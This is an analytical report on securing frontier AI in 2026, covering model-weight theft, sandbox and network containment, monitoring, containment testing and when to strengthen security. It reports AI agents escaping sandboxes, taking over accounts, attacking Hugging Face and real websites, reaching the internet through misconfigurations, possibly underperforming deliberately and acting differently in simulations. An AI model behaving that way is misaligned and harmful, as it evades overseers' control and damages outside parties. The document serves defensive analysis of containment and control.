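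Companies also have weak incentives to improve their security. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a foreign government could plant a backdoor in a company's systems for use in wartime without affecting the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't also puts itself at a disadvantage. Both arguments concern harm that falls mainly on the public, so a company's commercial judgement is a poor guide to how much security is enough.

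### What OpenAI requires at High and added for Astra

Appendix C.3 of the Preparedness Framework lists the security controls that OpenAI requires for a High model.

| Area | Requirements at High |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Identify likely attacks by outsiders and insiders, review the analysis regularly, and check that controls work |
| Layered defence | Combine physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption, and verify users and devices |
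| Access | Grant only the access a job requires, use multifactor login and managed devices, and log and review access |
| Development and suppliers | Review code, require several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and vet suppliers |
| Operations | Keep staff on call at all hours, fix known flaws consistently, and test defences with simulated attacks |
| Auditing | Use outside auditors and publish summaries of the results |

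The list is sensible, but much of it would suit any large technology company. OpenAI ties it to general standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP rather than RAND's levels. The appendix doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop or how many people may have access to the weights, only that access "may require additional approvals".

OpenAI's earlier *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) was more specific. It says the company set time limits on access and required several people to approve any access to storage containing sensitive weights. The research network also blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. These requirements are better because an auditor can check whether a company meets them.

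Staff may also fail to carry out a written requirement. The appendix calls for consistent patching and narrow access rights, yet in July 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited an unpatched flaw and a login that led to administrator rights. OpenAI rated at least one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A human thief could have used the same weaknesses.

OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for Astra in August and mentioned encrypted checkpoints in its September safety overview. It did not explain in either document what the enhanced protections are or which attackers they are meant to stop. OpenAI also decided to cut training off from the live internet, which should make theft harder.

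When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it said the model could cause severe cyber harm either through malicious users or by taking unauthorised actions itself. Theft would fall under malicious use, but the safeguards OpenAI describes for malicious use are mostly refusals, filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, which a thief can remove or avoid. OpenAI could name the class of attacker it is defending against without helping a thief much, even if it has good reasons to keep the details of its weight security secret. Its rewrite of the framework would be a natural place to do so.

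### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published more detail about its controls. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a system that lets only approved programs run, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network. The commentary counts this only as progress towards SL4, because Anthropic enforces the limit at the network level and SL4 requires hardware to enforce it. Anthropic has a public plan for further improvements, and the commentary reports a clear gap between the company's current security and its goals for roughly the next year.

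The commentary also reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. They apparently used the model where it was running and didn't take its weights. Anthropic could therefore shut them out, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen the weights.

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels. In its 2025 versions, the recommendations ranged from SL2 to SL4. Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that could carry out AI research almost without people, but only SL2 for a model that could substantially help people cause mass casualties. Nevo objects that SL2 doesn't protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. His objection applies equally to the cyber threshold, for which Google DeepMind also recommended SL2. Criminal syndicates are among the most likely buyers of a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks,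 so SL2 doesn't protect against some of the people with the strongest motive to steal it.

### When attackers have AI tools

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system should stop, but its lists of controls reflect what experts thought those attackers could do in 2024. RAND warned at the time that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. A company that keeps the same defences can therefore drop from SL3 to SL2 as attackers improve.

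RAND required four independent layers at SL4 because states have many zero-days and other capabilities that may be years ahead of public knowledge. Astra has since built its first exploit for a hardened browser in 29 hours. A criminal gang with a similar model would have an ability that RAND associated mainly with states, and RAND assumed a weaker gang when it wrote the SL3 list.

Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer of security, and the layers are independent. Two layers then let through one attempt in 100. If AI tools raise the chance for each layer to three in ten, two layers let through nine attempts in 100, and it takes four to bring the figure back below one in 100. These numbers are invented, but a company in this position would have to double its layers, from the two RAND requires for SL3 to the four it requires for SL4, just to keep the protection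 it had.

AI tools help with some kinds of attack more than others. A model that finds software flaws can't break into a building or place a spy on the staff. States therefore keep some of their advantages over criminals, and controls against physical theft should stay effective for longer than controls against hacking.

Defenders also have AI tools, and a frontier developer usually has the best model first, so it can search its own systems for flaws before most attackers have anything comparable. This gives companies good reason to expect that they can keep up if they do the work. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time from discovering a flaw to confirming an exploit for it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. An update schedule that seemed fast in 2022 would now leave a company exposed long after an exploit could be ready.

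### Copies made before the test

A model's weights exist from the first day of training, but a test may not reveal its cyber skill until months later. Suppose a developer trains a model for five months, tests it in the last month and only then strengthens its security. Encrypting its checkpoints at that point won't protect one that a thief copied in the fourth month. The developer may not even know about the theft, since RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups continue for years before anyone discovers them.

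A checkpoint stolen during development would be weaker than the finished model. A thief who took it before reinforcement learning would also have to do that training, which takes money and expertise. But a copy from the week before the developer tested the model could be almost as capable as the tested version. Astra's first strong results came only a few days before OpenAI announced stricter security, so any earlier copy of the same checkpoint had been under the older protections.

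A test-based requirement can also miss some versions of a model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that companies keep internal versions that may never go through a full evaluation, such as models without refusals and models trained to misbehave for safety research. Someone who stole a version without refusals wouldn't need to retrain it to remove them. The commentary proposes that companies inventory all their internal models. Any model riskier than the company's best public one would get stronger protection by default, enough to stop at least the state groups that SL4 covers.

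### How much time secrecy buys

The strongest practical objection to spending heavily on weight security is that some developers soon release similar models with open weights, which anyone can download and run for free. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If so, stealing a frontier model gives a thief only a few months' advantage over someone who waits for a comparable open-weight model.

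A lead of a few months is substantial at the current pace of progress. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The difference may be larger for complete attacks, because at least one open-weight model has done worse on cyber ranges than on narrow tasks.

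The delay also helps defenders. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a two-month effort to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. A security company had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Maintainers of such software have to confirm a flaw, test a fix, and warn the companies that distribute or host the software before publishing the fix. With four to seven months, they could complete a response like this and still leave website owners two to five months to install the fix. A thief who had the same model from the start could look for the same flaws while the maintainers were still working on them.

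Two things reduce this benefit. OpenAI expects the number of serious flaws that AI finds to rise sharply, and a small team of maintainers can't handle them all at once. Many organisations also take far longer than seven months to update their software, so a few months' delay does little for them. RAND gives the example of SamSam, ransomware that criminals used between 2015 and 2018, which relied on flaws identified between 2010 and 2012.

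So the objection doesn't justify weak security, but it affects which weights deserve the most protection. Once an open-weight model can do everything an old checkpoint can, guarding that checkpoint does little to prevent cyberattacks, although there may be commercial or biological-risk reasons to guard it. A developer with a limited security budget should spend most of it on protecting its newest and most capable models.

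Theft is also harder to prepare for than a public release. When a company publishes a model's weights, defenders find out immediately and can test the model or use it to find flaws in their own systems. A thief has good reason to keep the theft secret, so defenders who believe they have several months to prepare may already be under attack.

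## Containing a model during training and testing

Containment has to hold against the strongest model that will run in the environment, and no single failure may open a way out.

A developer should plan containment for the most capable combination of model, tools and agents it expects to run before the next security review, which may be more capable than what it runs today. A checkpoint late in a training run may be much better at hacking than an early one, and capability testing uses a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. Agents can also achieve more together than alone, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. A weaker model's environment needs the same protection as a stronger model's if the two share a network or login system, because the stronger model could escape through the weaker one's environment.

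A failure can be a software flaw, a stolen login, a wrong setting or a bad decision by staff. To meet the requirement, every route out must cross at least two barriers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A developer can check this on paper by assuming each barrier in turn has failed and asking whether an agent could then get out. Routes out include those to the internet, to the developer's other networks and to agents that should be isolated.

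OpenAI's rules come close to this. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that compromising one workload (such as a training run or a test) or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. In October, it added that it must always be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", as *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports.

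Both rules leave gaps. The August rule covers compromises, but a mistake can let a model reach the internet without one. In July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had attacked a real website during a capture-the-flag test. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected the test environment to the internet, and the fictional target had the same name as a real site. OpenAI says the models used neither a sophisticated escape nor a zero-day. In the October rule, the word "arbitrary" could be read as allowing limited access, but even one outside service may be enough for an agent to do harm or find a better route out.

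### OpenAI's measures by purpose

OpenAI changed its research environment in several ways after the Hugging Face incident. Each measure protects against a different kind of failure.

| Purpose | Measure | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate workloads | Sandboxes with few privileges, inside virtual machines | An agent attacks the computer it runs on |
| Isolate the network | A perimeter around the whole cluster | An agent gets out of its sandbox, or a workload has a wrong setting |
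| Separate workloads from one another | Fewer shared services, and contact only between authorised agents | One compromised service exposes many workloads |
| Limit access rights | Fewer standing privileges | An agent takes over an account |
| Remove the need for a connection | An offline copy of the web | Staff open a route to the internet because a task needs it |

OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its operating system. Simpler sandboxes share the kernel of the machine they run on, so an agent that can exploit the kernel can escape. Since Astra built an exploit for a hardened kernel in less than 12 hours, a shared kernel is a weak barrier against it. To escape a virtual machine, an agent also has to defeat the software that separates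 the virtual machine from the computer it runs on.

The same isolation rules cover programs that process a model's output. For example, a grading program might open a file that an agent wrote. If the program runs outside the agent's sandbox and has a flaw, the agent could use the file to escape.

A network perimeter limits the damage if a sandbox fails. In its November account, OpenAI describes perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. This protects better than blocking each workload separately, because staff can forget to block one. OpenAI reached this setup in stages. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused every frontier workload in its research clusters that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then restored a narrower way of running code and reviewed the workloads one by one.

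The separation isn't complete, however. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections after the incident for metrics, logging and authentication. Researchers need to see whether a training run is working, security staff need its logs, and both need to log in. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing require outside connections.

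Monitoring makes containment harder because monitoring data has to leave the environment, and an agent could use any connection that carries it as a way out. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what each connection accepts. A service that accepts only numbers in a fixed format is much less useful to an agent than one that accepts any text or file.

A shared service is a program that many workloads use, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents took over in the summer. Sharing saves money and effort, but a single flaw in the service can affect every workload that depends on it, and agents can use the service to exchange messages. Removing shared services helps with both problems, though the developer may have to run and patch many copies of the same program.

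Standing privileges are access rights that an account has all the time. If an agent takes over an account with permanent administrator rights, it gets those rights immediately. A developer can instead grant the rights for a particular task and withdraw them afterwards, so an agent that takes over the account at another time gains little. This makes the next step after a break-in harder, though it doesn't prevent the break-in itself.

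### The offline web

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from all frontier training and built what it calls an "offline world". Agents in training can still search, browse and use applications, but they work with stored and indexed copies of web pages, so anything they try to do to a website affects nobody outside. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments.

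A stored copy of the web also makes training easier to repeat, since every agent can get the same version of a page. But prompt injection remains possible unless someone has removed any hidden instructions that were in the pages when OpenAI saved them.

The collection of cached web pages is also a service that agents can reach, and a flaw in the program that delivers the pages could give them a way out of containment. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend attacking every service a model could reach during training, and The Indian Express reports that they give the internet cache as an example.

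According to Engadget, OpenAI will keep restricting live access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't described those safeguards. Without a stated test, commercial pressure could determine when the restriction ends, although OpenAI may reasonably find one hard to specify while its methods are changing so quickly.

### The failure of 20 September

On 20 September, a frontier model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, although its training already used an offline web in place of the live one. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model had found a way outside the offline world.

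The failure shows that an offline web offers limited protection. Stored pages give an agent less reason to look for the real internet and staff less reason to open a connection, but they don't close existing connections. The network controls were supposed to do that, but one wrong setting defeated them. OpenAI's environment still failed the requirement that no single failure may open a way out, about a month after the company had announced stronger isolation.

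Staff noticed much sooner than they had in the summer. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, during the training run. In May, a team had noticed some of the agents' activity, but the runs had continued for weeks.

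A response within about 18 minutes is good by the standards of most security teams, but an agent could send a message, post a file or exploit a badly protected website before then. The quick response probably limited the damage, but it doesn't make up for the containment failure.

### What monitoring has to cover

A monitoring requirement needs to specify which work it covers, how quickly an alert must reach someone, and what that person must do. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not cover all tool-using training and inference (running a model to produce output). In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November the monitoring also covered every internal deployment with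 tools.

This is better than covering only the work that seems riskiest. A developer can misjudge which work is risky, and an agent that has left its environment may reach a part of the system that nobody considered dangerous.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The burden of proof rightly falls on anyone who wants the activity to continue. In June, on-call staff had traced an alert to a particular test and advised that the test could continue.

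Under these limits, an agent could act for as long as an hour after the system flags a concern. Agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, but a more capable model might need less time. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore also recommend a system that can pause a run automatically before the agent does harm.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened and could have built the monitoring to catch the same behaviour. The September breach is better evidence because the model found a new route and the system still flagged it.

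OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the total compute of a reinforcement learning run, because the run includes both inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and a separate calculation that then adjusts the weights. Inference's share varies between runs, but if it were half, monitoring all of it would add about 10% to the total.

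Records need protection too, because investigators depend on them after an alert. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can change them, for instance in write-once storage. This helps only if the agent can't tamper with a record before the system stores it.

Monitoring can't replace containment, because it depends on being able to tell what a model is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In a statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre after the summer's incidents, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying on detection after the event "will not be enough".

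### Testing containment with the strongest models

A developer can test its containment by having models attack it. OpenAI has teams of agents, running on its most capable models for cyber work, try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. TechCentral.ie reports that the teams used hundreds of billions of tokens and included a version of Astra trained for security work, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI has set aside computing power to continue these tests and considers the results when it decides whether training can proceed.

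The tests found weaknesses in several parts of the environment, including almost every service OpenAI had left connected. The company says it responded with patches and tighter network limits.

OpenAI also reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A route that was difficult to use, or that triggered an alert, could still have existed. The result supports the view that containment and monitoring worked well together, but it is weaker evidence about whether containment would have held if monitoring had failed.

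*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success in a capability test is conclusive. The same is true when agents attack a sandbox. One escape proves that the sandbox has a hole, but if every agent fails, the developer learns only that these agents did not find one with the time and tools they had.

How much reassurance a containment test gives depends on how the attacking agents compare with the model being contained. The agents should be at least as skilled as that model, and developers should elicit their abilities just as thoroughly. The agents should also have a comparable amount of computing power, because a large training run can launch far more agents than a test does, and those agents may collectively try more escape routes.

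Suppose 3,000 agents each make one independent attempt to escape, and all fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, if 10,000 agents made the same attempt during training, about ten would succeed. Agents may also share what they learn, in which case their attempts wouldn't be independent and the first escape could lead to many more.

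The hardest problem is that a developer is usually training a model that will be stronger than any it already has. OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find weaknesses that today's models can't. Its guidelines suggest using checkpoints from the frontier run as attackers, after a safety analysis. This narrows the gap between the attacker and the model being trained, but the developer has to run the new checkpoint in an environment that may not be able to contain it.

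A developer that tests containment with attacking agents can give them advantages the contained model shouldn't have, such as the sandbox's source code and a map of the network. It can also start some agents outside the sandbox, as if the sandbox had already failed, and others with a stolen login. If those agents still can't get out, the developer has direct evidence that the remaining barriers work. If every agent starts in an intact sandbox, the agents may never reach the later barriers, which would leave those barriers untested.

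A developer can also measure how good its attackers are by planting flaws for them to find. If they find 18 of 20 planted flaws, or 90%, and also report 45 real ones, the developer can roughly estimate that there were 50 real flaws and that five remain. This assumes that real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones, which is optimistic. The exercise would at least show whether the agents were missing many flaws, through either lack of skill or deliberate underperformance.

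Even a good test result soon goes out of date, because researchers constantly change their environments and a new tool or setting can create a route that didn't exist during the test. Continuous testing, which OpenAI says it now does, is therefore much more useful than one large test before a training run.

### The AI Security Institute and Anthropic

AISI also had to rebuild its testing environment after agents acted against real people and organisations during a test in July. By 1 October, it had made the three changes it promised: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and redesigned tests and environments. Several AISI teams worked on this with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI describes the changes as only the first phase.

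Each change addresses something that contributed to the July incident. AISI had given the agents internet access by default, and now requires a reason for it. It had also been unable to monitor a test while it was running. The tasks were nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI wants to design its new tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what the model can do.

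Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, TechCentral.ie reports. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement. For cyber tests by outside partners, Anthropic added a monitor that checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the monitor can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a human reviewer.

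| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | None during frontier training | Only where a test justifies it | None in internal evaluations |
| Response to a suspected breach | Staff pause the activity unless they can rule out a real breach within 30 minutes | Monitoring blocks actions outside the test's scope | Monitoring can block the action and end the task |

AISI's rule is looser than a ban, but it suits an institute that has to find out what attackers could do with internet access. How well the rule works depends on who judges the reasons, how strictly they judge them, and whether they review each permission when a more capable model arrives.

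Where the monitor is accurate, blocking an action before it happens is a stronger response than calling a person, because it avoids the delay. However, false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, and in a cyber test much of that work looks like an attack. A developer could reasonably block anything directed outside the environment and leave less serious cases to human reviewers.

### The dispute over disconnection

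The most thorough way to isolate a model is an air gap, which means that no cable or wireless link connects the training computers to any outside network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that companies would then have to station research teams at data centres around the world. According to InfoCom, he also doubted that the added security would justify the burden if only one company did this.

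According to InfoCom's summary, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September, before the company announced its ban, that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The engineer still called sandboxing tractable.

Adler's objection is reasonable against an air gap but much weaker against what OpenAI did. OpenAI blocks its models' access to the live internet while its researchers continue to work remotely. This avoids most of the drawbacks he describes, but it leaves in place the connections for logging, metrics and authentication, which an air gap would remove. An air gap would also help protect the weights, which is why the SL5 Task Force's draft standard calls for one.

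His point about acting alone is that a company that slows its own research may lose ground to rivals that don't. But if a company stops its own agents from attacking other people's systems, those people benefit whatever its rivals do. His argument is therefore a better reason for common rules than for weak containment. Some companies could also start by physically disconnecting only the most dangerous capability tests, which need fewer researchers and tools than training does.

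Matthew Green asks whether sandboxing is enough to contain such agents. OpenAI's record since May gives good reason to doubt that it is. Green also says that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents' activity on public websites. A developer may therefore not know about every escape, and a lack of reported escapes is weak evidence that containment is working.

OpenAI now agrees that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It is unclear whether several imperfect protections can fail independently enough to make an escape very unlikely. The September breach suggests that OpenAI's protections at the time did not, since a single wrong setting let the model out. The later tests are more encouraging, but OpenAI ran them itself and has published only a summary of the negative result.

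### What is lost without the live internet

OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", but stored and simulated websites are imperfect substitutes. Stored pages go out of date and can't respond to a form, an order or a message as a real website would. Simulated websites can respond, but only in ways their builders anticipated. These limits matter for products such as OpenAI's Dots, agents that browse the web and use apps for their customers, because the models behind them have to learn to handle websites that change and sometimes break.

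Cutting off internet access probably harms testing more than training. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) describes security firms' argument that measuring a model's abilities requires realistic conditions. Unlike an attacker, a model in a sealed environment can't look up a recent flaw or download a new tool. A developer that treats the resulting score as the model's full ability may choose weaker protection than the model requires.

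A developer that cuts off a model's internet access for a test can make up for part of the loss by loading up-to-date tools and documents into the environment beforehand. Where that isn't enough, it could allow connections to a short list of approved sites and have a monitor block everything else. This takes more work than either an open connection or a complete ban, and each approved site adds a possible route out of the environment, so it makes sense only when the result would affect an important decision.

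Keeping a model offline also prevents developers from seeing how it behaves when its actions have real effects. A model may recognise that the web it is using is a copy and behave differently there, as AISI suspects Astra did in its simulation. A model that never has live access during training or testing may first reach the real internet at internal deployment, when it can also have access to the company's code and messages. A developer could avoid this by first giving the finished model limited live access in an environment that contains nothing else of value.

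## When the stronger security must be in place

Secure training environments take weeks or months to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. A developer that starts building only when a test shows that the model is dangerous will finish too late, unless it stops using the model until the work is done. To avoid stopping, it has to start earlier, on weaker evidence.

### Three triggers

A developer can tighten security when it has formally determined that a model has reached a threshold, when test results can't rule this out, or when it forecasts that a model will reach it. OpenAI acted for each of these reasons between December 2025 and September 2026.

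| Trigger | OpenAI's example | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026 | All work since the capability appeared, including the weeks of deeper testing |
| Result that can't rule the level out | OpenAI warns on 7 August 2026 that Astra may be Critical | Work between the last reassuring test and the new one |
| Forecast | OpenAI warns in December 2025 that its coming models will probably reach High | Any model that turns out more capable than expected |

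Waiting for a determination before strengthening security provides the strongest evidence but leaves the model under the old protections longest. OpenAI's fast-track procedure for urgent risks speeds up only the advisory group's review, and the deeper tests still take time. For Astra, 25 days passed between the warning and the designation. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 13% in 25 days. That growth matters less than what agents can do under the old protections in that time, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over just three days.

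A developer that strengthens security as soon as a test result can't rule out the capability level doesn't have to wait for deeper tests. But it still has to run a test first. Until OpenAI had its first strong results, agents using Astra worked under the older protections. A developer that tests once a month can strengthen its security a month late.

Only a forecast can give the developer time to build the stronger security before the capability exists. OpenAI gave its December 2025 warning to Axios about two months before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It also announced an advisory council of experienced defenders, which it said would start with cybersecurity. It had prepared similarly for the High threshold in biology in June 2025.

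Developers can underestimate a model when they forecast its capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not applied its model monitoring to the model that escaped in July. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed a more formal kind of forecast. According to Infocom, they want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, when cyber tests are still unreliable. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture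 the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, and a model may acquire much of its hacking skill that way. A developer that relied on perplexity alone could still be surprised during reinforcement learning, so it would need regular cyber tests as well.

### How large the margin should be

The margin is the gap between the capability level at which a developer starts strengthening its security and the level at which it needs the stronger security. Its size depends on how fast capability grows, how often the developer tests, and how long the upgrade takes.

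Let *T* be the threshold, *D* the time in which capability doubles, *E* the interval between tests and *L* the time needed to upgrade the environment. Suppose the developer starts the upgrade when a test shows a capability of at least *A*. In the worst case, the model reaches *A* just after a test. The developer finds out at the next test, *E* months later, and finishes the upgrade *L* months after that. By then the model's capability has grown to

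*A* × 2^((*E* + *L*)/*D*).

This must not exceed *T*, so the latest safe point at which to act is

*A* = *T* / 2^((*E* + *L*)/*D*).

| Doubling time *D* | Test interval *E* | Upgrade time *L* | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1 month | 2 months | 64% of the threshold |
| 8 months | 1 month | 2 months | 77% |
| 4.7 months | 1 month | 6 months | 36% |
| 4.7 months | 1 month | 0 | 86% |

The doubling times are AISI's estimates from February 2026 and November 2025. The test intervals and upgrade times are assumptions, but two months for an upgrade is close to the 55 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its restart of frontier training on 1 October. Six months is how quickly the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to its standard once they have done the groundwork.

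A single date for "stronger security" makes little sense because some protections take much longer to put in place than others. Staff can block a network connection in an afternoon, but a new building or a new kind of chip takes years. A developer should therefore calculate a separate start date for each protection and begin with those that take longest.

To use the formula, a developer must also express the threshold in units it can measure. Suppose its experts judge that a Critical model can complete cyber tasks that take a person 40 hours. This figure is invented, because OpenAI's definition contains no number. If the security upgrade takes two months, the developer should act when its models can complete tasks of about 26 hours. If it takes six months, the developer should act at about 14 hours. The developer couldn't use AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks to show that a model had reached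 either point, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

A developer that stops work immediately, instead of upgrading security while work continues, needs a margin only for the time between tests (last row of the table). OpenAI has made stopping easier by building what it calls a Control Room. IT之家 reports that this system can halt the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each workload to shut itself down.

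Pausing work helps with containment, because an agent that isn't running can't attack anything. It does very little for weight security, because a thief can copy a stored checkpoint as easily during a pause as before it. To protect the weights, a developer still needs the full margin, or at least a more secure place where it can move the files immediately.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that tests reveal a model's full capability. If they reveal only 80% of it, the starting point in the first row falls from 64% to 51% of the threshold. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, so its own rules imply some correction of this kind, but nobody knows how large it should be.

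It also assumes that the upgrade works. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Twenty-three days later, a wrong setting let a model in training reach the internet. An upgrade is complete only when someone has tested it, so *L* should include the testing time.

The assumption of smooth growth causes the most trouble. A doubling time is an average over many models, but a developer sees progress in jumps, as each new model replaces an old one. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run. Extending a curve through Sol's results on the range could not have predicted that change, because those results were all zero.

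Suppose a developer's current model is at 60% of the threshold, just below the level at which the developer would start upgrading security, and its next model is three times as capable. The new model would be at 180% of the threshold before the developer had begun the upgrade. To guard against a threefold jump, the developer would have to start upgrading at 33%, no matter how often it tested. It also has no reliable way of knowing how large the next jump will be.

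A developer decides when a large training run begins, so it can delay the run until it has finished and tested an environment that would contain a model much more capable than the current one. During the run, it can test checkpoints after set amounts of training instead of once a month, since a month of intensive training may change a model more than a month of ordinary progress across the industry. OpenAI did part of this in August when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the new requirements were in place.

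### The halt clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no numerical margin, but it is stricter about its top level, Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

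The clause has two weaknesses. First, it ends the halt once OpenAI has specified a standard, whether or not it has met that standard, although a separate provision requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Second, it doesn't define "further development". If the phrase covers all training, it prohibits safety training that might make the model less dangerous. If it covers only work that makes the model more capable, someone has to decide whether each experiment does that.

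### The pauses and restarts of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, and never stopped all of it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| Before 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
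| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security controls |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 20 September | Stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models after one reached the internet |
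| 1 October | Resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |

Only the pause of 7 August began with a capability test. The July and September pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in August. An incident is a poor trigger because the harm may already have happened, but it shows that a particular environment has failed against a particular model, which a capability test can't show.

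OpenAI paused only some of its Astra work in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* notes that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and could continue. OpenAI said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. Pausing those runs made sense, because a large run would have produced a stronger model before the company had shown that it could contain the existing one.

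The September pause covered more and lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents in its containment tests escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet before the company made repairs. Some of these weaknesses probably existed on 28 August, which suggests that OpenAI restarted its large run before testing the environment enough.

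### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. It was rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. When it designated Astra two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. The company has since published other rules, including its September guidelines for reinforcement learning and its November account of how it manages risk at each stage. It may also have adopted unpublished internal standards.

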